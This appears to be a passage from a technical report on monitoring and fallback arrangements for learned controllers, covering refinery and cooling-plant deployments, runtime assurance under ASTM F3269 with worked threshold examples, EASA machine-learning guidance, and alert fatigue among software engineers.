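| Reported use | Over four years | Nine months by 2018 | About three months each, on alternate days | Not given |
| Limits on actions | Fixed rules, values not given | Constraints checked twice | 59 on actions, 24 on readings | Not given |
| What ends AI control | An operator | An operator or a violated constraint | Either company, a violated constraint or no permitted action | Not given |
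| What takes over | Ordinary plant control | On-site rules | On-site rules | Not given |
| Model check during operation | None mentioned | Not among the eight mechanisms | Not among the triggers | None mentioned |

The announcement says only that Yokogawa connected the controllers to the plant's control system to use its existing safety functions. Several controllers working on one unit could make supervision harder, because each one's actions change the conditions that the others learned to handle. Operators now intervene much less, which is one of the project's benefits but also gives them fewer chances to notice unusual behaviour.

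These cases are few and probably favourable, since companies rarely announce a learned controller they switched off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly describes the two Trane sites as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers have a formal version of the same arrangement, called runtime assurance. A trusted monitor watches a controller that nobody can fully verify and switches to a trusted fallback when the controller misbehaves. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to the 1998 "simplex" architecture, in which a simple controller protects a complex one that performs better.

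A version is already in service on US Air Force F-16s. When a crash into the ground is imminent, an automatic system takes control from the pilot, pulls the aircraft away and then hands control back. The untrusted controller here is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

The main standard is F3269, or ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones. It requires designers to work out where the protection holds:

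D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions in which one fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect misbehaviour. If the monitor works at speeds up to 40 m/s and the fallback is safe between 15 and 60 m/s, the aircraft may use the learned controller only between 15 and 40 m/s.

Designers also set a trigger threshold far enough inside the safe region for the fallback to act in time. Suppose a drone must stay above 50 m and is descending at 5 m/s. If detection and switching take 1 s and the fallback then takes 2 s to stop the descent, slowing the drone at a constant rate, the drone drops 5 m in each stage, so the threshold must be at least 60 m. With a heavier load, the fallback might need 4 s, and the drone would sink to 45 m even though the monitor, switch and fallback all worked as designed.

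The threshold therefore depends on a model of how the aircraft responds to the fallback. The standard requires designers to account for every delay from sensor to completed recovery, and to use the system only in conditions where they have shown that it works. But it doesn't require a separate check that the aircraft still matches the model used to set the threshold. Designers who expect the load to vary can include that variation in the conditions or add a safety margin, but they can't do this for a change they didn't foresee.

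One requirement comes close to model-based fault detection. All data entering the system must pass a "dynamic consistency" check, which the standard defines as testing independently measured variables against known models of behaviour. A parity equation would fit that definition, but the standard's examples are much simpler: checking that a compass heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees, and looking for errors in messages between computers. A designer could probably satisfy the requirement with something close to limit checking. The check is meant to find bad data, so a drone with accurate sensors and a damaged propeller might pass.

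The standard also recommends that designers choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and write that rate into the aircraft's specification, but it doesn't set a figure. It further recommends preventing rapid switching between the two controllers. Both recommendations are best practices, which are weaker than requirements in the standard's terminology.

Certification could be a larger obstacle for a sophisticated monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor and fallback need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If a learned controller's function requires Level A, the strictest category, its monitor must meet Level A too. A check against a fixed altitude can meet that standard fairly easily. An invalidation monitor that solves an optimisation problem at every step, or relies on a learned model, would be much harder to certify.

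### European guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (EASA, 2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA describes this guidance as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive. One of its central ideas is the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Like the trained-range check in the Japanese refinery project, a check that an aircraft is inside this domain can miss a change in dynamics if the listed conditions stay normal.

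The second issue does not cover reinforcement learning. EASA says a proposed third issue adds it, along with "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. An automatic monitor matters most in such cases, because no operator would be there to suspect a fault.

Formal regulation is at an earlier stage. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes a three-month consultation on the first part of a two-stage proposal, which again concerns assistance and teaming. EASA wrote the proposal's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. An aircraft maker that wanted to fly a learned controller would therefore have to settle many of the details with the regulator case by case.

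### How software engineers treat alerts

Far more engineers monitor machine-learning systems in software companies than in plants or aircraft. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 of them, who worked on products such as chatbots, financial software and autonomous vehicles. The engineers checked their models' inputs and outputs and tracked the models' performance. Many complained of false alarms. People grew tired of these and silenced some of them, at the risk of missing a real drop in performance.

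When real problems are rare, most alerts are false, as with detectors for rare faults in plants. A team that checks 50 inputs once a day, with a 1 per cent chance of a false alert on each check, will get about 180 false alerts a year. It might have two real problems in that time.

The engineers' remedies were similar to those in the cooling plants. They retrained their models often, kept older versions to fall back on, and added simple rules to catch bad outputs. Staff at ENEOS Materials also say they can go straight back to the current model if the next one doesn't work.

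Eighteen interviews can't show how common these practices are. Most such systems also make predictions or recommendations rather than control machinery. An engineer can often leave a doubtful alert about a recommendation system until the next morning, and an older version of the model is usually a safe replacement. But if a machine's dynamics have changed, an older version of its controller may be just as wrong as the new one, because both learned from the machine before the change.
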